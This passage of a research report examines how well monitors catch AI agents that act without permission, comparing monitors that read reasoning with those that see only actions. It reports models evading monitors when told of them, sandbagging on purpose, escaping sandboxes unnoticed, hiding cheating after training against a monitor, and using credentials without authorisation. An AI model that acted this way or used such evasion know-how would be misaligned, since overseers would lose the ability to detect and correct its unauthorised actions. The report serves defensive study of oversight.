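In December 2025 OpenAI published a much broader comparison, a suite of 13 evaluations across 24 environments. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's behaviour, which can be misbehaviour, such as deception, or something harmless, such as relying on a hint. AISI's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as the extent to which an agent can be caught doing something undesirable. A permission monitor needs monitorability in this narrower sense.

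The suite has three types of evaluation:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the agent's environment, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell why the agent's behaviour changed.
- Process evaluations use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
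- Outcome-property evaluations use something researchers can measure reliably in the result, such as whether the agent's code cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict it from the agent's reasoning or actions.

Judging a pending call most resembles the outcome-property type. In the other two types, a monitor that reads the reasoning has a built-in advantage, because two agents can give the same answer for different reasons, and a monitor can't tell from the answer alone which reason applied.

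OpenAI's charts score monitors by a measure called G-mean². By the usual definition of the G-mean, this is

G-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. The monitor in the invented example of 1,000 calls, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, would score 0.78. A monitor with a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 20% would get the same score, but it would block one in five permitted calls. The score is a reasonable summary of how much information a monitor extracts, but an operator can't use it to work out how many violations the monitor would catch at a false positive rate that users would tolerate.

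In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions and final outputs. Monitorability was generally good, but it was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about sycophancy (going too far to please or agree with a user). This is discouraging for permission monitoring, because overeager agents may also overstep to please the user.

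OpenAI tested its own models up to GPT-5 Thinking and three outside models whose full reasoning it could read: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek R1. It judged most of the leading reasoning models of the time fairly monitorable. Those scores are now a historical baseline, since Taylor and colleagues found in late 2026 that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

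### Longer reasoning and stronger monitors

In the suite's tests, models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times the pretraining compute of the smallest, and compared them at equal ability in maths, science and coding. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model takes extra computing and loses a little ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

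OpenAI also asked the agent a follow-up question after it had finished, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and gave the monitor the agent's reasoning in response. This improved monitorability, especially for agents that had originally reasoned little, and asking repeatedly improved it further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the agent's answer, without the reasoning. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

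A pre-execution check could use the same technique while a call is pending. In the password case, the harness could ask the agent, "Who authorised you to use this password?" This would be most useful when the agent had written nothing about permission. The replays of Mythos 5 give some reason to think this could work. When asked, the agent usually admitted that the attack was out of scope if it had enough evidence, although it still attacked when left to continue.

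Among monitors judging GPT-5 Thinking, larger and more capable ones were generally more accurate, and reasoning monitors improved when they reasoned for longer. In a separate comparison using o4-mini as the agent, longer reasoning by the monitor improved accuracy faster when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions. OpenAI took this as a sign that monitoring the reasoning might scale better than monitoring actions alone as agents become more capable.

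### The monitor that did worse

The 2026 result points the other way. According to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in a security simulation that involved no real systems. AISI gave the monitor transcripts in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation:

| What the monitor saw | Violations missed |
|---|---|
| Record of actions | 19% |
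| Record of actions and full reasoning | 51% |

The monitor was a newer model than the agent, so the result doesn't fit Howe and Carroll's finding that reasoning mainly misleads weak monitors. It also goes against the trend in OpenAI's suite, where better monitors made better use of the reasoning.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 doesn't state how many transcripts AISI compared or why the monitor did worse. If the monitor gave one verdict on each transcript and judged the same set both times, there were at least 37 transcripts, the smallest number that could produce both 19% (7 misses) and 51% (19 misses) after rounding. With 37 transcripts, a simple 95% confidence interval for the increase in the miss rate would run from about 12 to 53 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless most of the transcripts came from a handful of near-identical scenarios.

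Exame doesn't report a false positive rate for either condition, which makes the increase harder to interpret. The reasoning might have made the monitor worse at telling violations from permitted behaviour. Or it might have made the monitor less likely to flag any action. In that case the monitor would also have raised fewer false alarms, and a lower threshold for flagging could have recovered some of the lost recall. The same problem affects Baker and colleagues' result in reverse.

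The test also covers only one pair of models. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. However, thezvi, discussing the same system card, notes that monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Monitors that see only actions can also miss unauthorised ones. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes another AISI test, in which a monitor without access to the reasoning failed to raise an alarm in 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave the weakest of several simulated sandboxes.

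### Why the reasoning might have misled it

One possible cause is that the agent persuades the monitor, because GPT-6 Astra often argues that it has permission when it doesn't. Exame doesn't identify the simulation, but if it resembled the one in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra would also often have written that its surroundings were fake. A monitor might then have concluded that no harm was possible and passed the transcript, even though the action broke the rules. To test for persuasion, AISI could remove only the passages in which the agent justifies itself and see whether recall recovers.

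The extra text might also have distracted the monitor. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Martin and Roger in which monitors became less accurate as the amount of harmless material around a dangerous action grew. AISI's work on Astra's clipped style also suggests this, since AISI's tools missed fewer remarks when they assessed each message separately. But OpenAI found that longer reasoning usually helped monitors, and Astra tends to write less reasoning than earlier models. Padding the record of actions with harmless text of the same length as the reasoning would show how much of the increase comes from length alone.

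AISI notes that models from the same family may share blind spots. This could matter widely, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical practice. But a shared blind spot doesn't explain the increase by itself, because the two models were just as closely related when the monitor was given only the actions. The blind spot would have to concern the reasoning in particular. For example, if both models had learned the same habits of argument, the monitor might be unusually likely to accept its predecessor's justifications. A monitor from another developer should then be less likely to accept them, but AISI couldn't test this on the full reasoning while OpenAI's restriction applied.

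Of these explanations, persuasion has the most support from other sources, including Anthropic's estimate that Mythos 5's reasoning would have justified its conduct to a monitor. Anthropic's comparison of inputs for auto mode is less useful because Anthropic didn't test the reasoning separately.

### Better monitoring without the reasoning

Two studies from autumn 2026 show that monitors can also improve a great deal without reading any reasoning. One used a monitor that blocks pending calls, and the other used monitors that score finished work.

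*HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a three-part harness around the monitor's decision. A trigger decides whether a proposed tool call can run at once, should be blocked, or needs the monitor's judgement. The monitor receives the user's request, the steps so far, and the proposed call with its arguments and a description of the tool. It returns a decision to allow or block the call, a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and, if it blocks the call, a short instruction for the agent. A feedback component then helps the agent continue safely.

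The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, improve the design. It tried a change to each part separately, wrote a guide to what had worked, and then revised one part at a time for up to ten rounds. The researchers turned off reasoning in the agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the monitor had none to read.

They measured "safe success", the share of cases in which the agent finished the user's task and the attack failed:

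| Benchmark | How the attack reaches the agent | No defence | HARDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | A covert task in its standing instructions | 16% | 50% |
| AgentDyn | Instructions planted in tool outputs | 82% | 94% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Misleading information from its environment | 63% | 76% |

On SHADE-Arena, HARDE prevented 98% of attacks, up from 39% with no defence, and the agent finished slightly more of its tasks. This result comes from at most 14 test cases, run three times.

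Much of the benefit came from the harness's feedback component rather than the monitor's verdict itself. When Liu and colleagues removed that component on SHADE-Arena, the harness still prevented 92% of attacks, but safe success fell from 50% to 15% because the agent rarely recovered from a block.

A weak monitor needed even more support. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on AgentDyn. In an unimproved harness, it stopped every attack, but the agent finished only 14% of its tasks, compared with 93% with no monitor. With HARDE's improvements, it still stopped every attack and the agent finished 95%. Qwen3-8B did better when fixed triggers handled more of the risk, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the stronger monitor, could trace an action back through a long record to the instruction that caused it. Advice written for DeepSeek-V4-Flash made Qwen3-8B worse on two of the three benchmarks.

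Ben-Levi and colleagues gave weak monitors facts that ordinary software had extracted from the record. They used 1,037 transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a system administration task and a hidden malicious one, such as stealing passwords or weakening a firewall. The creators of the transcripts had refined the attacks to look less suspicious to three monitors and had removed all the agent's reasoning.

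In the basic set-up, a monitor works in two steps. It reads the whole transcript and picks out suspicious actions, and then it scores only those actions from 0 to 100. The monitors scored completed runs to decide which ones a person should review, so they could not block anything. Ben-Levi and colleagues added three kinds of hint to the transcript:

- Provenance links connect actions that touch the same file or other resource. They can show, for example, that the agent wrote a script early on and ran it much later.
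- Security scanners flag material such as secret keys and commands that change administrator rights.
- A task contract lists what the user's request allows and prohibits. A separate model writes it from the text of the task alone, and fixed rules then compare each observed effect with the list.

Checking an action against the task contract is similar to checking it against the record, which a permission monitor has to do. For the revenue report, a contract might allow changes to the report's code and queries to the sales database. A login to the billing database would then stand out. The agent could not influence the contract, because the model that wrote it would never see the agent's text.

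The hints improved all six monitors' ability to rank attacks above harmless transcripts. At a false positive rate of 5%, recall rose for five of the six, by up to 19 percentage points for the weakest monitors and up to 8 for somewhat stronger ones. Even so, Qwen3.6-Flash, one of the better performers, caught only 52% of the attacks. Most of the gain did not come from the contract. When the researchers removed it in a smaller test, recall fell from 51% to 45% for one monitor but rose slightly for the other two.

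The study also complicates the argument that hiding an agent's reasoning protects a monitor from persuasion. Ben-Levi and colleagues had a model classify 1,200 misses by monitors without hints. In 621 the monitor had not detected the attack, but in 273 it had fully described the harmful behaviour and then accepted an innocent interpretation. The agent's reasoning can't have caused this, because the transcripts contained none. Commands, file names and code comments can make an action look legitimate, and a monitor can also produce an innocent explanation itself. Adding the hints corrected 23% of these misjudgements.

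The more capable models did better as monitors when warned that the agent might be trying to deceive them. A sceptical warning raised GPT-5.4-mini's recall from 43% to 60% but lowered that of the weaker GPT-4.1-mini from 18% to 14%. A more neutral warning raised the weaker model's recall to 31%. The same warnings are worth trying on a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning.

### Separate monitors for actions and reasoning

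Two separate monitors could apply the rule that reasoning may add a block but never lift one. Both receive the user's messages and the operator's rules. The first also receives the pending call, and the second receives the agent's reasoning instead. Neither receives the other's verdict, and the harness blocks the call if either verdict is to block.

Suppose the actions monitor misses 20% of unauthorised calls and the reasoning monitor misses 40%. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

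0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08

So of 1,000 unauthorised calls, the actions monitor would miss 200, the reasoning monitor would catch 120 of those, and 80 would run.

The false positives nearly add up. If the actions monitor wrongly blocks 2% of permitted calls and the reasoning monitor wrongly blocks 4%, again independently, the share that at least one of them blocks is

1 − (0.98 × 0.96) = 0.059

or 5.9%, just under the sum of 6%.

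Independence is the optimistic case. The general rule is to multiply the actions monitor's miss rate by the share of *those particular misses* that the reasoning monitor also misses. That share could be far above 40%:

| Share of the actions monitor's misses that the reasoning monitor also misses | Unauthorised calls that get past both |
|---|---|
| 40% (independent) | 8% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 80% | 16% |
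| 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the reasoning monitor adds only false positives. Even when it catches some of the calls that the actions monitor misses, adding it can be worse than adjusting a single monitor's threshold. In the earlier invented example, lowering that threshold cut the miss rate from 20% to 8% and raised the false positive rate from 2% to 10%. An operator who switched at random between those two thresholds could get a miss rate of about 14% at a false positive rate of 5.9%. With these numbers, adding the reasoning monitor is better than adjusting the threshold only if it misses fewer than about 70% of the calls that the actions monitor misses.

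Both monitors can miss the same action because they make similar mistakes or because nothing they read reveals the problem. Using models from different developers should reduce similar mistakes, although usually only the agent's developer can give a monitor the raw reasoning. It can't help when the evidence is missing. If the agent reuses last month's billing figures and never writes that it is doing so, both monitors will probably approve the edit.

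If one monitor reads only the actions, a second reads the reasoning, and a flag from either blocks the action, then adding the reasoning can't increase the number of misses. If AISI had used this setup in its test, the combined miss rate could not have exceeded 19%, the rate at which its monitor missed when it read only the actions.

When the two monitors are kept fully apart, the reasoning monitor can't detect that an agent has described one action and attempted another, because it doesn't see the call. The operator could show it the call as well, as long as the actions monitor stays isolated and its blocks still stand. The limit on misses would be the same, but the two monitors would share more of their evidence and probably make more of the same mistakes.

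### Where reasoning has helped and where it has hurt

Reading an agent's reasoning has helped monitors most when they knew in advance what counted as misbehaviour and the agent was open about it, as in Baker and colleagues' experiment. It has also helped monitors judge why an agent did something, as in OpenAI's intervention evaluations. Both benefits depend on the agent being open in its reasoning. Forkast reports that a monitor given only GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had a recall below 11% when Astra was instructed to evade oversight.

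Reading the agent's reasoning has made monitoring less accurate when a single monitor judged the agent's explanation and actions together, so that the explanation could excuse the actions. That happened with Howe and Carroll's small models, and it may have happened in AISI's test. There is much less evidence of harm with current models than of benefit with older ones, and it consists mainly of one comparison whose result is unexplained. But the evidence of harm is closer to the job of a permission monitor, which has to decide whether an agent was entitled to act and often has the agent's own argument that it was.

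## Whether agents can keep their reasoning from giving them away

An agent's written reasoning helps a monitor only if it contains evidence of the unauthorised action, and that evidence may be missing for three reasons. The agent may control what it writes and leave out whatever would alarm a reader. It may be able to do the work without writing out its reasoning. Or training may have taught it to omit whatever drew a penalty, even if it has no plan to hide anything. During 2026, models became much better at controlling their written reasoning and at working without it, although most of the worrying results come from tests in which researchers told the model to hide something.

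### Testing control over the reasoning

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from early 2026, describes a test called CoT-Control. The test has over 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid a certain word. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without using "chromosome" in its reasoning. The score, called controllability, is the share of cases in which the reasoning follows the instruction.

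Researchers can test whether a model can control its reasoning by asking it to keep a certain word out. This is a harmless stand-in for hiding a plan, since a model that fails at it probably couldn't keep a plan out of its reasoning either. Ideally researchers would test models that had goals of their own to hide, but it is much easier to measure whether a model can follow a user's instructions about its reasoning.

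At first, models usually failed to follow instructions about their reasoning. OpenAI tested 13 models, and no current frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum from the accompanying paper, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Models often noted that they were breaking an instruction and then kept breaking it. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used the word and then used it four more times. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance in their reasoning by at most four percentage points.

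OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that point. It also began publishing the controllability score of each new frontier model as an early warning.

The warning came in September, with the system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI compared models on reasoning of similar length, because longer reasoning is harder to control. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens (pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word), Astra followed instructions about how to reason in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. In one example, the models were asked for the name of a historical official but told to think about anything except the question. The two older models wrote down a candidate answer in their reasoning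 anyway, while Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

It would be a mistake to join these figures to others measured at different lengths:

| Measurement | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at 10,000 characters of reasoning | 0.3% | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, at 750 to 1,250 tokens | – | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
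| AISI, length not specified | – | – | 48% | 93% |

Ten thousand characters is roughly 2,500 tokens, at least twice the length used in the second row. These tests therefore don't establish that controllability rose from 0.3% to 60.9% between GPT-5.4 and Astra. Only comparisons within a row are safe, and in both rows that include Astra, its controllability is much higher than Sol's.

OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. In the earlier study, this kind of training cut one small model's controllability by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise Astra's reasoning to any significant extent, and quite confident that changes in the model's design did not cause the increase. The increase goes together with Astra's greater ability to work without writing out its reasoning.

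A high score shows that a model could hide things on request, but not that it does. According to Инк, a Russian business publication, OpenAI researchers found that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI's December 2026 report found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in real use.

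### What happens when the model knows about the monitor

OpenAI also tested Astra directly against monitors. In one test, researchers told it to attack a honeypot, a decoy planted in the systems around a hacking exercise, because it had made no such attacks unprompted. When they didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When they added a message saying that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it, the monitor's recall fell substantially. Astra wrote much less, and some of its successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings came with no reasoning at all. OpenAI did not see Sol react this way to merely being aware of a monitor.

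In two other tests, researchers told Astra to underperform on purpose, once on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and once on coding tasks. The table gives the recall of the monitors:

| Astra's instructions | Reasoning only, Astra told of the monitor | Reasoning only, Astra told to evade it | Full record, Astra told to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the honeypot | Well below the 100% baseline | Lower still | 100% |
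| Answer questions wrongly | About the same as when not told | Below 11% | Close to 0% |
| Underperform on coding tasks | About the same as when not told | 0% | 2.1% |

On the multiple-choice questions, the reasoning-only monitor caught Sol nearly every time, even when Sol was told to evade it. Knowing about a monitor changed Astra's behaviour in only one test, but telling it to evade the monitor worked in all of them.

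The full record includes the agent's actions, which help more when the act itself looks wrong. An attack on a decoy server looks wrong, but a wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. The monitor in the last column, the general-purpose first layer of OpenAI's own system, had close to zero recall on the multiple-choice questions for Sol as well. A pre-execution check deals with tool calls, so the decoy server is the closer comparison for an agent that logs in with someone else's password. The edit that reuses last month's billing figures is more like the wrong answer. An operator also can't assume that a monitor with the full record will do best, because in AISI's test adding the reasoning raised the miss rate from 19% to 51%.

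Two further tests gave the agent an ordinary coding task along with a secret one. In the first, the secret task was to sabotage a reconstruction of OpenAI's services, for instance by disabling monitoring. Astra evaded reasoning-only monitors much better than Sol did, but it almost never evaded a monitor that had the full record and a low threshold for flagging. OpenAI's production system did less well, sometimes failing to give the sabotage top priority, the level that pages the security team. In the second test, the agent had to escape a flawed sandbox, and it never escaped without the full-record monitor flagging it. Astra was also more likely to reveal the secret task in its text when it had more room to reason.

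The system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reported that in some tests the model had become even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages that thezvi quotes.

Astra can hide only so much of its reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol secret maths problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve, and told them to slip the answer into a piece of software without the monitor noticing. Neither model managed this. Astra solved the problems, but a monitor with the full record always found the working. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. That is reassuring about elaborate sabotage, but simpler misbehaviour, such as using a password the agent has found, might still evade the monitor because it takes very little thought.

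### Ordinary use

OpenAI stresses in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its findings on evasion rest largely on tests that pushed the model to evade. When OpenAI had its models redo the final step of past coding tasks by its staff, the monitor raised about half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol. It also raised minor flags on fewer tasks, 13.6% for Astra compared with 19.5% for Sol. However, it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, the category closest to the password case.

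OpenAI counted misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, so some of the improvement could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detected. When OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model wrote that it might be in a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this doesn't account for misbehaviour that left no trace in the reasoning.

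Astra also does better on tests that count outcomes, which are less exposed to this problem. In simulated workplace tasks designed to tempt agents into mistakes such as unauthorised payments or data leaks, Astra caused an unintended outcome 3.4% of the time and Sol 18.8%. With instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol. Astra probably does overstep less than its predecessor, and a change in its writing is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

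Even when the agents are under no pressure to hide anything, though, Astra's reasoning gives monitors less evidence than Sol's. On the evaluation suite that OpenAI introduced in 2025, a monitor that reads only the reasoning does worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, and a monitor that reads the full record generally does worse too. Astra also produces empty or nearly empty reasoning more often. A monitor that sees only actions does better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra hid one kind of violation less skilfully.

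According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind also acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and in a test before its release the model wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. But when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records or weaken monitoring, their reasoning about it stayed transparent. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

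### Working without writing

A model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning doesn't have to produce text and keep incriminating details out of it. This ability weakens the argument from necessity that Korbak and colleagues made in 2025, which relied on hard tasks forcing a model to use written text as working memory.

AISI tests how well a model can reason without writing its reasoning down by having it answer competition maths problems immediately, with no working. It rates each problem by how long a strong student would need. AISI's December report, as described by 凤凰网科技, found that Astra could solve problems that take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested earlier could solve problems that take about 6. An earlier AISI estimate, in the September system card, was based on the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time, and gave Astra 30.9 minutes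 and Sol 3.6. Both comparisons suggest an increase of roughly seven to nine times. AISI cautioned in September that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

Competition maths differs greatly from office work, and planning a series of tool calls takes other skills. But an agent may need less unwritten reasoning than a mathematician does, because it reads the result of each call, so the record of its actions can serve as part of its memory. Finding a password and trying it takes two or three calls.

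A November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If so, developers can't easily avoid this ability, since better pretraining is one of the main ways they make models more capable. Инк reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and also linked the loss of transparency to design choices, training methods and the wish to save computing power. Developers have more control over these factors than over the effect of pretraining.

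If an agent writes out no reasoning, a monitor can judge only its actions. In AISI's test with simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave the weakest sandbox got past a monitor that saw only actions. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unnamed newer model that AISI calls DERWENT.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of its runs in the weakest one. AISI also used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions, so here too the danger comes mainly from short, simple steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

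### What training can teach a model to leave out

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues showed that training an agent against a chain-of-thought monitor can destroy the signal the monitor relies on. They made the monitor's verdict part of a coding agent's reward, so the agent lost reward for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, the agent quickly learned to conceal its intentions and kept cheating without the monitor detecting it.

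Training rewarded the agent more for cheating when its reasoning didn't mention the cheating, so it learned to leave that out without being told to hide anything. It could also have earned the reward by not cheating, but when honest solutions are hard to find, leaving out the incriminating text is easier than solving the problem.

In its early 2026 study, OpenAI reaffirmed a commitment not to apply this kind of pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. It has sometimes broken that commitment by accident, grading models' reasoning in some training runs, and it later published an investigation of the consequences. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system to detect such grading automatically, scanned earlier training runs with it, and concluded that the lapses were unlikely to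 have had substantial effects on monitorability. Redwood's reviewer found that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

Accidentally grading the reasoning probably does less damage than the 2025 penalty did, because that penalty specifically targeted confessions. But the lapses show that a policy of not grading the reasoning needs enforcement, even at the company that published the experiment.

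### When a block explains itself

A pre-execution check that reads the reasoning could create similar pressure even if no one grades the reasoning. Suppose the monitor blocks the login in the password case and shows the agent the sentence that triggered the block, "nobody gave it to me for this job". The agent could then try the login again without writing that sentence.

Within a single session, the agent's instructions may be enough to stop it from trying to get round a denial. When OpenAI tested how agents respond after auto-review denies an action, Sol tried to get round the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, and Astra never tried.

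The bigger risk arises if a developer later uses such sessions for reinforcement learning and rewards the agent for finishing its task. Sessions in which the agent admits that it lacks permission are blocked more often, so they receive less reward than sessions in which it makes the same call without the admission. Over many rounds, training would favour leaving the admission out. This is an inference from how reinforcement learning works, and neither the 2025 experiment nor OpenAI's tests of auto-review settle it. The experiment penalised the reasoning directly. Auto-review doesn't read the hidden reasoning, so an admission there can't trigger a denial.

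If the inference is right, the pressure on an agent to leave admissions out of its reasoning depends on how much an admission changes the monitor's decision. The pressure is high if the monitor relies on admissions. It is low if the monitor checks every call against the record of what the user and operator have granted, because the monitor would then refuse the login with or without an admission, and the agent would gain nothing by leaving it out.

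Developers could also keep blocked sessions out of training, or leave the reward unchanged when a monitor intervenes, as OpenAI does when its after-the-fact monitors flag a training sample. Giving no reason for a block would hurt the agent's work, since in the tests of HARDE an agent that got no guidance after a block rarely recovered. The refusal could instead state that there is no record of the billing team's approval, so that the agent learns what to obtain but not which sentence to drop from its reasoning.

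### Looking inside the model

One way to avoid depending on text is to use activation probes, the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring, which read a model's internal activity. A model can't hide this activity from a probe by writing less, because the activity occurs whether or not the model writes.

So far probes only supplement chain-of-thought monitoring. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026 and based partly on interviews with 25 experts, concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for it. The experts disagreed about whether watching and controlling actions would be enough to prevent harm. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. It has said it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond some limit, which it has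 not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations.

A probe trained to recognise deception might react to an agent that is knowingly hiding something, but it might miss an overeager agent that has wrongly concluded that the request covers the password. That agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, so its internal activity might look like that of an agent doing its job. Even a correct alarm would give the harness only a score, so another monitor would still have to check the record to find out which permission was missing. Customers of closed models also can't run probes, because probes need access to the model's internals.

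### Treating missing reasoning as a warning

Operators could instead have the harness apply a stricter standard when an agent is about to do something consequential and its reasoning doesn't explain why it's allowed to. In the earlier invented example, the database login scored 35 when the agent wrote nothing about permission, so the threshold of 50 didn't block it. A threshold of 30 for unexplained calls would block it, without affecting calls whose reasoning cites a permission that the record confirms. The harness could also send unexplained calls to a person.

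This would have caught the honeypot attacks that came with no reasoning. An agent would also have less to gain by leaving out the admission. But no published test shows how well it works, and it has two obvious difficulties.

Reasoning is often missing, usually for innocent reasons. Astra, for example, often writes little on routine work. The problem is worse for anyone who has only the summaries that developers provide. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks. A rule that treated every gap as suspicious would put most of such a session under stricter checks, so the rule would have to apply only to calls that matter, such as those that cross a sandbox boundary or use a credential the operator didn't supply.

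The other difficulty is that a model can fill the gap with text that explains nothing, such as Astra's sunlit desk, which would pass any test of length. The monitor would have to check whether the reasoning accounts for this particular call, and an agent that controls its reasoning well could supply a plausible account. Asking the agent to be more open may not help either. On a set of coding tasks, Astra made its reasoning less monitorable when OpenAI told it to, but seemed unable to make it more monitorable. A stricter check on an unexplained call should therefore require evidence from outside the agent, such as a message from the billing team, and not just a longer explanation.

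## What checking calls costs in delay and wrongly blocked work

A pre-execution check must not be so burdensome that people turn it off. It delays the agent, uses computing power, blocks some calls the user wanted, and may need a person to settle doubtful cases. Most published figures come from monitors that don't read the agent's hidden reasoning, and reading that reasoning would add to at least some of these burdens.

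### Waiting for a verdict

A fixed rule like those in Aegis adds only milliseconds, but a language model takes much longer. A two-stage check reduces the wait by using the slow stage only where the quick one finds something suspicious. If the first stage takes *t*₁ seconds on every call, and the second takes *t*₂ seconds on the share *f* that the first one flags, then

average delay = *t*₁ + *f* × *t*₂

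The first stage of Anthropic's auto mode flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls. Suppose, with invented timings, that the first stage takes 0.5 seconds and the second, which reviews only flagged calls, takes 6. The average delay is then 0.5 + 0.085 × 6, or about 1 second per call, compared with 6 seconds if the second stage reviewed every call. Over 200 checked calls, the agent would wait about three and a half minutes instead of 20. The time saved shrinks as the first stage flags more calls, and if it flagged half of them, the average delay would be 3.5 seconds.

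The timings are invented because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its own. Anthropic mentions the classifier's delay only as a reason not to check routine file edits. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI tracks the delay that auto-review adds, and they acknowledge that the feature "sacrifices speed for security" compared with giving the agent full access, but they give no figure.

The closest public measurement of approval delay in Codex comes from SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of records from coding agents. Across 338,000 tool calls, the time from the model issuing a call to the harness recording the output exceeded the command's own running time by an average of 1.38 seconds. The median gap was 0.16 seconds, nine calls in ten had a gap of 0.31 seconds or less, and one in a hundred had a gap of 10.2 seconds or more. The gap includes starting the shell, scheduling,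 and any wait for a person or a reviewing model, so it is an upper limit on the delay from approval. A gap of 0.31 seconds or less is probably too short for a language model to have reviewed the call. The figures fit a system in which most calls need no approval and a few wait a long time, although the records don't show which calls needed approval.

Wu and colleagues built an approver that judges a command by its observed effects. Its median decision time was 3.2 seconds, and 95% of decisions took no more than 6.4 seconds. Running the command in isolation first, to observe these effects, added about half a second if the approver allowed the command and 1.5 seconds if it blocked it. With about ten approvals per task, the agent waited more than half a minute in total. When the approver couldn't see the effects, its median time was almost the same, but its slowest decisions took nearly twice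 as long.

Smaller models can be much faster. *JevVibe* (2026) timed two models at identifying types of security weakness in code. The median time was 1.53 seconds for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.24 seconds for Jev, a specialised classifier. If a permission check used models with those speeds as its two stages and still flagged 8.5% of calls, the average delay would be under 0.4 seconds. But judging permission is a different task, and a small model might flag far more calls.

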